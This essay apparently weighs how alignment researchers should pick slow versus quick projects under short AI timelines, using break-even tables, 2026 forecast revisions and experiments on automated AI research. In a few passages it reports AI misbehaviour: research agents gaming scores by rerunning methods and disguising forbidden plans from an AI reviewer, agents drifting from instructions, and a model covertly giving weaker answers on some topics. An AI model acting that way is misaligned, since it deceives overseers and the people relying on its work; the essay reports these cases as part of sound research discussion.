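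But these are mostly signs that a method could become useful. A technique can run on a large model without making it safer, and Wentworth's update does not describe any practical use of natural latents, though they had been his main focus for two years. He also doubts that work is on the right path at all if it does not address a shared problem. This may be a good way to choose topics, but it makes his claim hard to test, because if a programme produces nothing useful for ten years, one can always say that it was studying the wrong problem.

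A researcher can make the argument more useful by naming the approaches that would benefit. For example, a theory of goals that would help with interpretability, evaluations and the design of training has three chances to be useful early. The researcher can also ask people who work on those approaches whether the lack of such a theory is what holds them back.

### If no quick approach can work

Another argument for slow projects holds even if AI will probably arrive soon. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers someone who is convinced that catastrophe is likely in the near term and that no available approach can make it less likely. Near-term work would be useless by assumption. A slow project would be the better choice even with only a small chance of finishing, because it could help if AI took longer than expected.

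The logic is valid, but it depends on near certainty that near-term approaches will fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI arrives before a theory is finished, and a 10% chance that the theory works if it is finished. Its overall chance of success is then 2%. If there is a 5% chance that near-term approaches can work, a near-term project that would help only if AI arrives early has a 4% chance of being useful, so the theory has to be worth twice as much to match it. If near-term approaches have a 50% chance of working, the theory has to be worth 20 times as much. The theory is the better choice however little it is worth only if that chance is exactly zero.

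Few people can justify a figure close to zero. The post's author does not hold the view, and favors funding a variety of projects because some approaches could plausibly work soon. One reader objected that people had barely tried most near-term approaches, so nobody could be confident that all of them would fail. The argument also leaves out attempts to delay AI, which could help in the near term by giving slower research time to finish.

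Christiano makes a more moderate case. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. People would then need a new approach, and he expects they could gain months or years to find one, but not decades. They would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies and might not be able to trust research done by AI, so he would rather do some of the thinking now.

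This gives theory a role as a backup without assuming that everything else will fail. But Christiano also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that AI will take over anyway because companies implement them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. The argument applies especially to researchers who are good at engineering and have no unusual talent for theory.

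### Whether it is too late for theory

The commenter jacob_cannell made a different objection under Wentworth's 2022 post. He argued that theorists tend to contribute to a technology first and engineers last. Others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with aircraft. If AGI is less than ten years away, he reasoned, most of the important theory must already exist, in fields such as statistics, optimisation and neuroscience. He advised against starting a research career that would produce nothing for five years. If AGI is less than five years away, he suggested becoming a research engineer or getting to know the people who will matter.

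All of his examples are theories that help people build AI. The theory needed to align it may not exist yet, and companies can build AI without waiting for it. In aviation, for example, the Wrights first flew in 1903, a year before Ludwig Prandtl presented his theory of the boundary layer, which helped engineers understand drag and stalling. Aircraft designers could still use the theory because they had decades in which to learn from crashes. AI developers might not get that chance, so the example supports the claim that the period in which theory is useful can end before anyone has developed the theory.

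How early the research must finish depends on what a company would have to change to use it. ARC hopes to produce a better loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, which a company could in principle add to an otherwise familiar training process. But ARC expects that it will need to observe structure as it forms during training, so a company would need the method before it started training the dangerous model. A theory that only helped people interpret a finished model could arrive later and still be useful.

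Theorists might also prepare for the wrong kind of AI. Christiano is less worried about this because he thinks his 2016 description of what transformative AI would look like fits the systems of 2026 well. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the last ten years.

The career advice is more convincing than the claim that the theory is finished. With a median of five years until AI arrives, a student who needs five years of training has only an even chance of producing anything before it does. A mathematician who could contribute to ARC's work within a few months is in a much better position, particularly if Christiano is right that researchers might be able to tell within a year that an approach is failing.

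## Leaving unfinished research for AI systems to continue

A theory that is half finished when AI arrives could still be useful if AI systems finish it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that this gives people with short timelines a reason to work on problems that would take human researchers decades.

The argument starts from the expectation that AI systems will do alignment research, first as assistants and then independently. People can hand over a line of research only if they have described it clearly enough for an AI system to continue. Otherwise they have to rely on the AI's own judgment about what is worth studying. A partly developed agenda gives them another option, and the better they understand it, the more precise their instructions can be. So even someone who is sure that AI will arrive soon has reason to work on an agenda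 that is decades from practical use, because progress in the last few years or months before AI takes over the research still matters.

Nesov mainly had in mind decision theory, which asks how an agent should choose, and agent foundations, the kind of mathematics Kosoy works on. He thought the argument mattered less for interpretability of language models and AI control, because they could be useful soon anyway. The theory of goals from the earlier example is a good test case. If AI systems took over research at the start of 2029, the researcher would have done two of its six years of work.

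### How much value could survive a handover

The effect on a researcher's choice depends on *s*, the share of a project's value that survives if AI arrives first and AI systems take over the work:

*expected value = full value × [P(finished in time) + P(not finished in time) × s]*

The table gives a slow project's break-even multiple against a one-year project, again with a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median of three years. Both projects have the same *s*.

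| Share of value that survives (*s*) | Five-year project | 25-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 256 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 61 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.3 |

For the 25-year project, *s* matters far more than it does for the five-year one. (As before, a forecast with a long tail brings the 256 down a lot, to around ten on the Kokotajlo forecast.)

Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If that means *s* is 10%, the 25-year project has to be about eight times as valuable as the quick one. He did not show a calculation, but a rough estimate gives a similar figure. Capable AI researchers have to exist while people can still act on their results, someone has to put them to work on this agenda, people have to be able to trust the results, and the notes have to improve on what the AI would have done without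 them. If each condition halves the value, *s* is about 6%.

Commenters questioned the trust condition most. Haiku thought that AI systems able to do the research would already be misaligned, and that safety research could not keep up with capabilities research even from an equal start. A research agenda reduces the need to trust an AI's choice of topic, but people still have to trust its work or check it themselves. Developers cannot yet certify that a system is trustworthy. Anthropic's pre-release audits, for example, missed severe misalignment.

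The time available to hand over the research and use the results depends on takeoff speed. Another commenter, David Manheim, thought superintelligence might be a long way off even if an early form of AGI came soon. Aligning the early AGI would not necessarily solve alignment for superintelligence, so slow research could still have years to become useful.

Charbel-Raphaël was more worried about the quality of the agendas. If current work on agent foundations is heading in the wrong direction, giving it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas. He thought it might be better to leave less guidance but make it higher quality, perhaps about research methods or how to verify results. Time spent on theory also leaves less for monitoring or policy work, which could help with the systems about to arrive.

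He also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in an argument that lets them carry on as before. The argument could still be right, but researchers can check themselves for this bias. Preparing work for AI systems should change what they write and which problems they work on first, so someone who accepts the argument and changes nothing is probably using it as an excuse.

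### Problems with a score

The closest test of Nesov's premise comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tackled ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could then look at the other agents' results and try again. The researchers hid the test questions from the agents and did not tell them about one further benchmark.

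The top-scoring method for every problem also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data brought the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

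Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, giving them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the people closed 20%. The setup favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

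The experiment most relevant to Nesov's view compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well on the problems tested, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not measurably help either.

But both groups had read the same survey of human research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The agents also stayed close to the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed an approach from 2023. They apparently benefited from years of published research but not from one more idea that someone had developed in a day. Such agents might never come up with an agenda that few people have written about unless somebody pointed them to it, which supports Nesov's argument.

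All of this happened on problems where an idea could be tested on a benchmark in about an hour. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had also outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, another problem with a clear score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge.

### Problems with a proof

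Theory can also be well specified. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until others could use the model.

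Some of the proofs were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest themselves. OpenAI did not publish the problems that the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of theory are still beyond it.

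The speed matters for research whose steps have to be done in order. In September, OpenAI said the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The solution took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At that rate, a model could produce about 40 results of this size, one after another, during a six-month takeoff.

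People need much longer to check the work. OpenAI published the solution on 8 September, and four weeks passed before a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the proof in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. But if each step towards a theory of goals needed a month of human checking before the next could start, only six steps would fit in a six-month takeoff.

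A computer can check whether a proof follows from its definitions, but not whether the definitions describe what people care about. If the researcher leaves behind a good definition of a goal and twenty conjectures about it, a system like OpenAI's might settle many of them within days. OpenAI's results are weaker evidence that AI could supply the definition itself.

The model may need less direction than Nesov expected, at least in pure mathematics. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had come up with them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this, according to Infobae. Mathematicians value an interesting new theorem wherever the question came from, but an alignment researcher needs answers to particular questions about AI systems.

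### Open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished AI papers. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

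The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were similar to the authors' own. They responded badly when early tests failed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and neither started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts for many of the same reasons the authors later gave, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their usage budget unused.

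Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The original researchers had spent months on questions the agents had to answer in days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the problem was not specific to one model.

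By design, the agents received no hints about promising approaches, so this experiment does not show whether a partly developed agenda would have helped. The agents did not need a person to suggest the first idea, but they might have benefited from notes explaining why a bad early result was no reason to abandon it. Repeating the experiment and giving half of the agents the researchers' early notes would test Nesov's claim on the kind of problem he had in mind.

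### Who would put AI systems to work on it

Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter on Nesov's post, pointed out that an agenda is useful only if somebody has AI systems pursue it. He expected the leaders of AI companies, or AI agents they trusted, to decide whether that happens. Researchers should therefore make their work credible and get others to agree on how it would help. He also thought companies might want human experts to supervise many agents that were good at engineering but not at managing research. Theorists with recognised credentials or good relations with those companies would be more likely to be hired.

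Jurkovic also advised people to delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering was cheap. For many machine-learning experiments, it already is. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour on model usage for each agent and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A researcher at the end of 2026 might still put off a large software project that agents could build more easily next year, but has less reason to put off a simple experiment. (Jurkovic acknowledged that engineering can also be what makes a research direction credible.)

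John Wentworth thought Jurkovic was wrong about who would be in charge. He argued that no company had a lasting lead, and that outside researchers could use a company's best models on their own agendas if just one company sold access. He concluded that theorists should learn to use AI systems well as researchers instead of trying to persuade company leaders.

Lucas Teixeira, another commenter, replied that companies would still control most of the computing power. Once AI could automate research, he argued, companies would use a larger share of it for their own projects, and outsiders could not keep up. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all. He also expected companies to keep selling their models, because building a model and using it well require different skills.

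Thane Ruthenis gave reasons why AI companies might stop offering the public their best models. Releasing a model that was very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and a model that could easily run a business might earn its developer more if the developer kept it. Companies might also sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress sped up enough, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with the equivalent of GPT-2 while companies used GPT-4.

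Events in 2026 support parts of both positions. Anthropic first held back its Mythos-class models because they could find software vulnerabilities, as Ruthenis might have predicted. In June it released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model secretly gave weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI, and that Anthropic estimated this would affect 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it. Flagged requests would now go to the older Opus 4.8, according to the company's statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

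The restriction kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Anthropic's strongest model, although they could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Wentworth would have expected. A theorist is less likely to be affected. Anthropic's examples of restricted topics, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), were training pipelines, the infrastructure for training on many machines, and chip design. A request to prove something about a definition of goals looks nothing like these. ARC might have more trouble, because it wants to change how companies train their models.

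OpenAI's mathematical model would be more useful to a theorist, but OpenAI had not released it when it published the manuscripts, a month after announcing the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* notes that the company had offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. Outsiders can therefore expect access to good models, but not always the best ones. Ruthenis suggested that a sympathetic organisation arrange early access for trusted alignment researchers. Anthropic has promised biologists something similar, though their riskier requests to Fable still go to a weaker model.

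Teixeira's concern about computing power looks less serious for work that AI can already do. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each, Chen and colleagues would have spent at most $960 per problem on model usage, not counting the graphics processors. An outside group could afford that, but it could not afford to match a company running thousands of agents to make AI more capable, so Teixeira could still be right about which kind of research would finish first.

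### Writing for an AI reader

Researchers write academic papers for readers who already know why the question matters, and they present the approach that worked. Notes for an AI system should instead start with what the theory is for and with cases that any good definition has to get right. A theory of goals, for example, should probably imply that a chess program has the goal of winning but that a river does not have the goal of reaching the sea. A model that behaves well only when someone is watching should not count as having the goal of behaving well. Checking a definition against such cases can show that it describes the wrong thing, even if it is consistent.

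If a researcher can state a conjecture precisely, writing it in Lean would let a computer check an AI's proof of it. Each Lean statement needs a plain-language version beside it so that a person can see whether the two still match. The notes should also include conjectures that nobody can yet state precisely, labeled as such, with an explanation of what is missing.

Some of the test cases should stay out of the notes. An AI that has seen every case could fit a definition to them without solving the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark for this reason, and they still caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents reran a method hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. A theory has no benchmark that could reveal what a reviewer misses, so hidden cases would be even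 more useful.

Researchers should describe failed attempts in more detail than they would in a paper. A note like "We tried defining goals by what a system predicts, and it did not work" might lead an AI to abandon the idea or waste time repeating the same attempt. The researcher could more usefully write that the definition failed for systems with memory, that nobody tried it on simpler ones, and what result would justify giving up. They should also record which open problem matters most. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed the most serious faults but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight.

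One long document is probably a bad format for handing over unfinished research. The agents in that study increasingly ignored their instructions as the days went on, including limits on the length of the paper. Chen and colleagues had each agent start every attempt in a fresh session and read a file listing what it had already tried. A researcher could likewise divide an agenda into short tasks, each with its own purpose, background and test of success.

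Writing for AI systems also affects which research to do first. The commenter Mis-Understandings argued that if AI assistance is coming soon, the most valuable things to leave behind are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work. For the theory of goals, that means looking for test cases and possible fatal objections before proving routine results. Publishing early would also help, because AI agents seem to follow the literature and company leaders who have never heard of a project are unlikely to assign agents to it.

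A researcher can try this now with a small question they have answered but not published. They could give one group of agents the question alone and another group the question with the notes they had before they found the answer. If the notes make no difference over several attempts, the researcher should rewrite them or assume a lower value of *s*.

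## How much a changed forecast should change the choice

Prominent forecasts of AI progress changed in April, August and November 2026, and a researcher who switched projects each time might never finish one. In August 2022, John Wentworth argued that alignment researchers can ignore nearly all changes in such forecasts.

### Wentworth's 18 months

Wentworth estimated that it would take about 18 months to implement the best alignment idea available at any given time, run some basic tests and deploy it. (He thought the real figure was probably under six months, but allowed for people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take.) If AI will take off within 18 months, he argued, researchers should implement the best idea they have. Otherwise, they should look for better ideas and improve their basic understanding, whether takeoff is three years away or thirty. Experiments might be the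 best way to improve that understanding, so the work need not be theoretical.

Wentworth thought decisions about people depended on a longer period. A brilliant student might need three to five years of study before making important progress, while an experienced researcher could contribute immediately but might have little room to improve. The choice between them depends on whether AI is more or less than about five years away. He thought the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years could matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but not for most decisions.

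The break-even multiple is one way to check this. The table compares a slow project with a one-year project, again assuming a constant yearly chance that AI arrives.

| Median time until AI arrives | Five-year project | 25-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 30 years | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 years | 1.03 | 1.2 |

Wentworth is close to right about the five-year project, because few people can estimate the value of research well enough for the difference between 1.3 and 1.03 to affect their choice. But moving from a 100-year median to a 10-year one more than quadruples the value the 25-year project needs, so his claim depends on his view that good foundational work produces useful results along the way and hardly any project takes 25 years to become useful.

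### Objections to the argument

A commenter called sudo thought Wentworth was considering only two activities, developing better ideas and implementing the best current one. Sudo argued that many ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. For example, paying engineers to build the best current idea into companies' models might waste money if AI is far away but be very important if it is close.

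Wentworth replied that timelines do matter if there is a "nontrivial probability" of takeoff within about 18 months, but most people making forecasts at the time were confident that there was not. If implementation took five years instead, he would care a little about the difference between timelines of 10 and 100 years, and hardly at all about the difference between 30 and 100. Other commenters raised the dispute about architecture described earlier.

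Zach Stein-Perlman worried that readers would take a claim about alignment research as a claim about strategy in general, when people working on policy find timelines useful for setting priorities. Wentworth asked which policy decisions depended on timelines. He thought even a plan as drastic as buying up the chip companies would look good only if AI was about five years away, since new companies would enter the market in roughly that time.

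In *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* (2022), Nathan Helm-Burger accepted most of Wentworth's premises but rejected his conclusion. He expected mainstream methods to lead to AGI in 5 to 15 years, but saw about a 5% chance of a much more sudden takeoff within five years, and perhaps 10% in the five years after that. He thought such a takeoff could come from a group that copied the human brain's abilities without its compassion, or from a small team that happened to find a far better algorithm. An AI that could improve itself without much more computing power might be out of control within a month or two.

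Helm-Burger concluded that mentoring and research with many sequential steps were worth less than people assumed. He wanted someone to build a secure environment for testing new models, including ones with unfamiliar designs. People would need one eventually, so early work on it would not be wasted, and persuading developers to use it would take time.

But a 5% chance of sudden takeoff is a weak argument against mentoring. It reduces the expected value of a five-year investment by only 5%, which would change the decision only if the alternative was already almost as good. The case for the testing environment is stronger, because it depends on how few people were preparing for a sudden takeoff and how much the environment would help if one happened.

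### Applying the 18-month test in 2026

By Wentworth's test, timelines matter much more now than they did in 2022. The next table shows the chance that AI arrives within six months, 18 months, and two and a half years. Wentworth estimates that implementation would take six months, or 18 months with an allowance for delays. A researcher about to start a one-year study needs to look two and a half years ahead, because the result would still take up to 18 months to implement.

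| Median time until AI arrives | Within 6 months | Within 18 months | Within 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 10 years | 3% | 10% | 16% |
| 5 years | 7% | 19% | 29% |
| 3 years | 11% | 29% | 44% |
| 14 months | 26% | 59% | 77% |

The last row corresponds to the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thought in the same month that AI systems might take over within 6–12 months. Wentworth's conditions for ignoring timelines no longer hold for someone who believes either forecast. Ord gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, which implies perhaps a 6% chance within 18 months. Someone who shares that view could still reasonably follow Wentworth's advice.

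The 18 months may also be getting shorter. Another commenter, Jack R, asked whether Wentworth expected AI to take over more deployment work before AGI. Wentworth answered that if implementation got faster, timelines would matter only over an even shorter period. Anthropic used inoculation prompting in a released model about four months after the method's publication, so six months seems realistic for a simple change to training. Six months is much too short for better security, which could take companies years. A researcher should therefore use the implementation time of their own kind of work.

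### The revision of April 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half. The table gives the break-even multiple for a five-year project against a one-year project, with both starting in April 2026. It is only an illustration, because it treats the Automated Coder's arrival as the deadline, although alignment research would probably still be useful after that. It also assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, which neither forecaster does.

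| Forecaster | Median before | Median after | Multiple before | Multiple after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The two medians moved by similar amounts, but Kokotajlo's multiple rose by about 60% and Lifland's by about 20%. The same shift has a larger effect when the median is already close. Moving a median from 20 years away to 18.5 would have raised the multiple by only about 1%.

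Even a 60% rise affects few decisions. On Kokotajlo's forecasts, the revision reverses the choice only if the slow project, when finished in time, is worth between 2.1 and 3.4 times as much as the quick one. A slow project worth five times as much is still the better choice after the revision, and one worth 1.5 times as much was already the worse choice before it. On Lifland's forecasts, the range is narrower, from 1.6 to 1.9 times.

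In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that the ratio between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's waiting times had grown, and asked why their forecasts were not converging. Lifland replied that this ratio is a poor measure of how differently two people should act. If one median was a day away and the other ten days, the ratio would be large but the practical implications would be almost the same. He thought the difference in years was also a poor measure, because a one-year difference matters more when AI is close, and suggested looking for a measure between the two.

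The break-even multiple gives more weight to differences between short timelines, as Lifland wanted, but it fails his first test. Medians of one day and ten days give huge and very different multiples, even though nobody with either median should start a five-year project. A more useful test is whether two forecasts lead to different choices among the projects someone could actually do.

### What better timelines are worth

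Tristan Cook tried in 2022 to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. He used a model from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which calculates how quickly a single funder should spend all the money available for reducing AI risk. Money spent on research or on influence over AI developers makes the world better prepared for AGI, while money saved earns interest. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation improves. The funder wants the spending plan with the highest value of

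*Σ P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(success if it arrives in year t) × discount for year t*

The discount covers other catastrophes that could make the work irrelevant before AGI arrives.

Cook then compared two AGI timelines. The short one had a median of 2027, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2025 and 75% by 2030. The medium one had a median of 2039, with 25% by 2030 and 75% by 2060. He worked out the best plan for each and calculated how well it would do if the other timeline was right. The scores below are discounted chances of success for a problem of medium difficulty.

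| Model | Correct timelines | Score of the plan for the wrong timelines | Score of the plan for the correct timelines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and influence | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Research and influence | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Building or using capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 19% |
| Building or using capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 47% |

Cook's summary gives a gain of 40% for someone who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and 20% for the opposite move. He seems to have swapped the two figures. In both his examples and his discussion of them, the gain is larger for people who were wrongly confident in short timelines, because they would otherwise have spent money early instead of letting it grow. He added that moving towards short timelines was probably worth more than the model's estimate, because he thought other people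 in the field were spending too slowly.

Adjusting the plan gained almost nothing when the funder's confidence in short timelines changed by less than ten percentage points, and little even when it went from 40% to 60%. An uncertain funder already has a compromise plan that is close to the best one, so a slight adjustment barely changes the result.

An individual researcher usually has to choose one project, so a revised forecast matters only if it changes which project is best. In the earlier example, the theory was a better choice than the monitoring study when AI had a 30% chance of arriving in 2029. If the relative odds of 2036 and 2046 stay the same, the theory remains better until the chance of 2029 reaches 56%. A revision from 30% to 50% therefore wouldn't change the choice, but one from 50% to 60% would, and switching to the monitoring study would raise the expected value from 5.9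 to 6.9. When a small revision does change the choice, a researcher can benefit from it more than Cook's funder would.

### Problems with the model

The exact percentages deserve little confidence. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, which Cook estimated himself. He said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treats research that others would do anyway, especially on long timelines. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI.

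One commenter, who had built a rival model, objected to the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the budget can't just look for the best plan, because they also have to consider how other funders will respond, which turns the problem into a game. The commenter also found a mistake in the formula for spending after a "fire alarm", a point at which everyone learns that AGI is close. The mistake made the value of spending before or after the alarm depend on the units used for money. The commenter thought the model's mistakes made its numerical conclusions unreliable.

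Cook replied that this mistake did not affect the main results, because they assumed no spending after an alarm, but he had not yet checked the other criticisms. He also thought that assuming a single funder was a good enough approximation, because people in the field shared the same goal. It is a bad approximation for one researcher, who controls a tiny part of the total effort.

Researchers also cannot save unused time for later, as a funder can save money and earn interest on it. But they can use a month to learn something that improves their later work, which is the choice that Cook and Corlouer's second model describes.

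### Building capacity or using it

In the second model, a funder has a stock of capacity made up of skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. Capacity grows if the funder leaves it alone. The funder can also "crunch", using some of it on work that reduces risk directly but soon goes out of date. For example, asking a policymaker for a favour uses up trust that took years to build.

Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should use 5–10% of capacity each year if the median forecast for AGI is 2030. If the median is 2040 or 2050, the best rate is at most about 3% in the early years, with most of the effort saved for around the time AGI is likely to appear. They warned that the result is sensitive to the probability of AGI in the next few years. Their distribution made that probability very small, and a higher one would have favored more direct work early on.

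The same reasoning gives a rough rule for someone deciding whether to train for another year before starting a particular piece of work. Waiting makes the work better by a fraction *g*, but AI might arrive in the meantime. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median *m* years away, waiting is worthwhile if

*(1 + g) × 2^(−1/m) > 1*

| Median time until AI arrives | Improvement needed to justify a year's wait |
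|---|---|
| 14 months | 81% |
| 3 years | 26% |
| 5 years | 15% |
| 10 years | 7% |
| 20 years | 4% |

Cook and Corlouer assumed that the community's capacity was growing by 40% a year, falling eventually to 20%. A student who improves by 40% a year should keep training with a three-year median but not with one of 14 months. An experienced researcher who improves by 5% a year should start now unless AI is likely to be well over ten years away. (The rule leaves out whatever else they could have achieved during the year, so the true thresholds are higher.)

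Revising the forecast from ten years to three would raise the improvement a student needs from 7% to 26%, which is still below the student's 40%. The experienced researcher should have started under either forecast. The revision would most affect someone in between, who is improving by perhaps 15% a year.

### How much time to spend on forecasting

Cook also sketched a simple model of whether someone should stop to think about timelines, which he called "highly flawed". Suppose AI is *N* years away and a researcher spends *T* of those years improving their forecast. If their yearly output then rises from *a* to *b*, the time was well spent if

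*(N − T) × b > N × a*

With six years left and a 20% rise in output, the researcher could spend up to a year on the forecast and still get more done overall. But they cannot know in advance that their conclusions will change. If there is only a one in ten chance that thinking harder leads to the 20% improvement, the average rise is 2%, which justifies spending about six weeks on the forecast. With 14 months left, it justifies about eight days. Accurate timelines matter more as AI gets closer, but there is less time left to use them.

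Most researchers can do better by reading existing forecasts than by making their own. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov suggested that people had studied timelines so much because the answer helped them decide whether to work on AI safety at all. Far more people face that decision than choose between alignment projects. He thought another hour of forecasting was by then worth less than an hour spent on other questions.

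The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on frontier AI development, goes further in *Enough about AI timelines*, arguing that a good estimate can be worth making once but most later updates make no difference to someone with a strong plan. On this view, a plan so fragile that every small update matters is "probably too finicky" to be worth pursuing. A reader replied that timelines matter even for PauseAI's political strategy, because they affect whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI.

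Cook's results support the claim about small updates. The argument is weaker for large ones, because a good research project can still depend on timelines. For example, a theory might be extremely valuable but take six years to develop. If every good theory takes that long, a researcher can't remove the dependence on timelines by choosing a better topic.

### When to reconsider a project

A researcher who is partway through a project should compare the time it still needs with the time an alternative would take. Suppose that in April 2026 someone was two years into a five-year theory and would need six months of learning before starting a one-year project. The theory would take three more years and the alternative a year and a half. On Kokotajlo's forecasts, the revision raised this person's break-even multiple only from 1.3 to 1.6, whereas it rose from 2.1 to 3.4 for someone starting from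 nothing.

The comparison so far includes only one quick project, but the researcher could finish two in the three years the theory needed. To match them, the theory had to be worth 2.4 times as much as each one before the forecast changed and 2.8 times as much afterwards. Including both projects makes switching look more attractive, but it looked almost as attractive before the change.

Forecasts also reverse direction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, which it defines as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The table converts some of these medians into break-even multiples for a five-year project against a one-year project, and includes the later shift of about a year and a half in April 2026.

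| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Multiple | Lifland's median | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 3.0 | 2032 | 1.4 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 1.8 | January 2035 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 2.4 | About mid-2033 | 1.5 |

By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away, which puts the multiple above 3 again. A researcher who followed his forecasts and had a slow project worth 2.5 times as much as a quick one would have chosen the quick project in January 2025, the slow one a year later, and the quick one again that August. If each switch set them back six months, they would have lost twelve of about twenty months. A researcher who followed Lifland's forecasts would have stayed with the slow project throughout, even though his median moved by three years.

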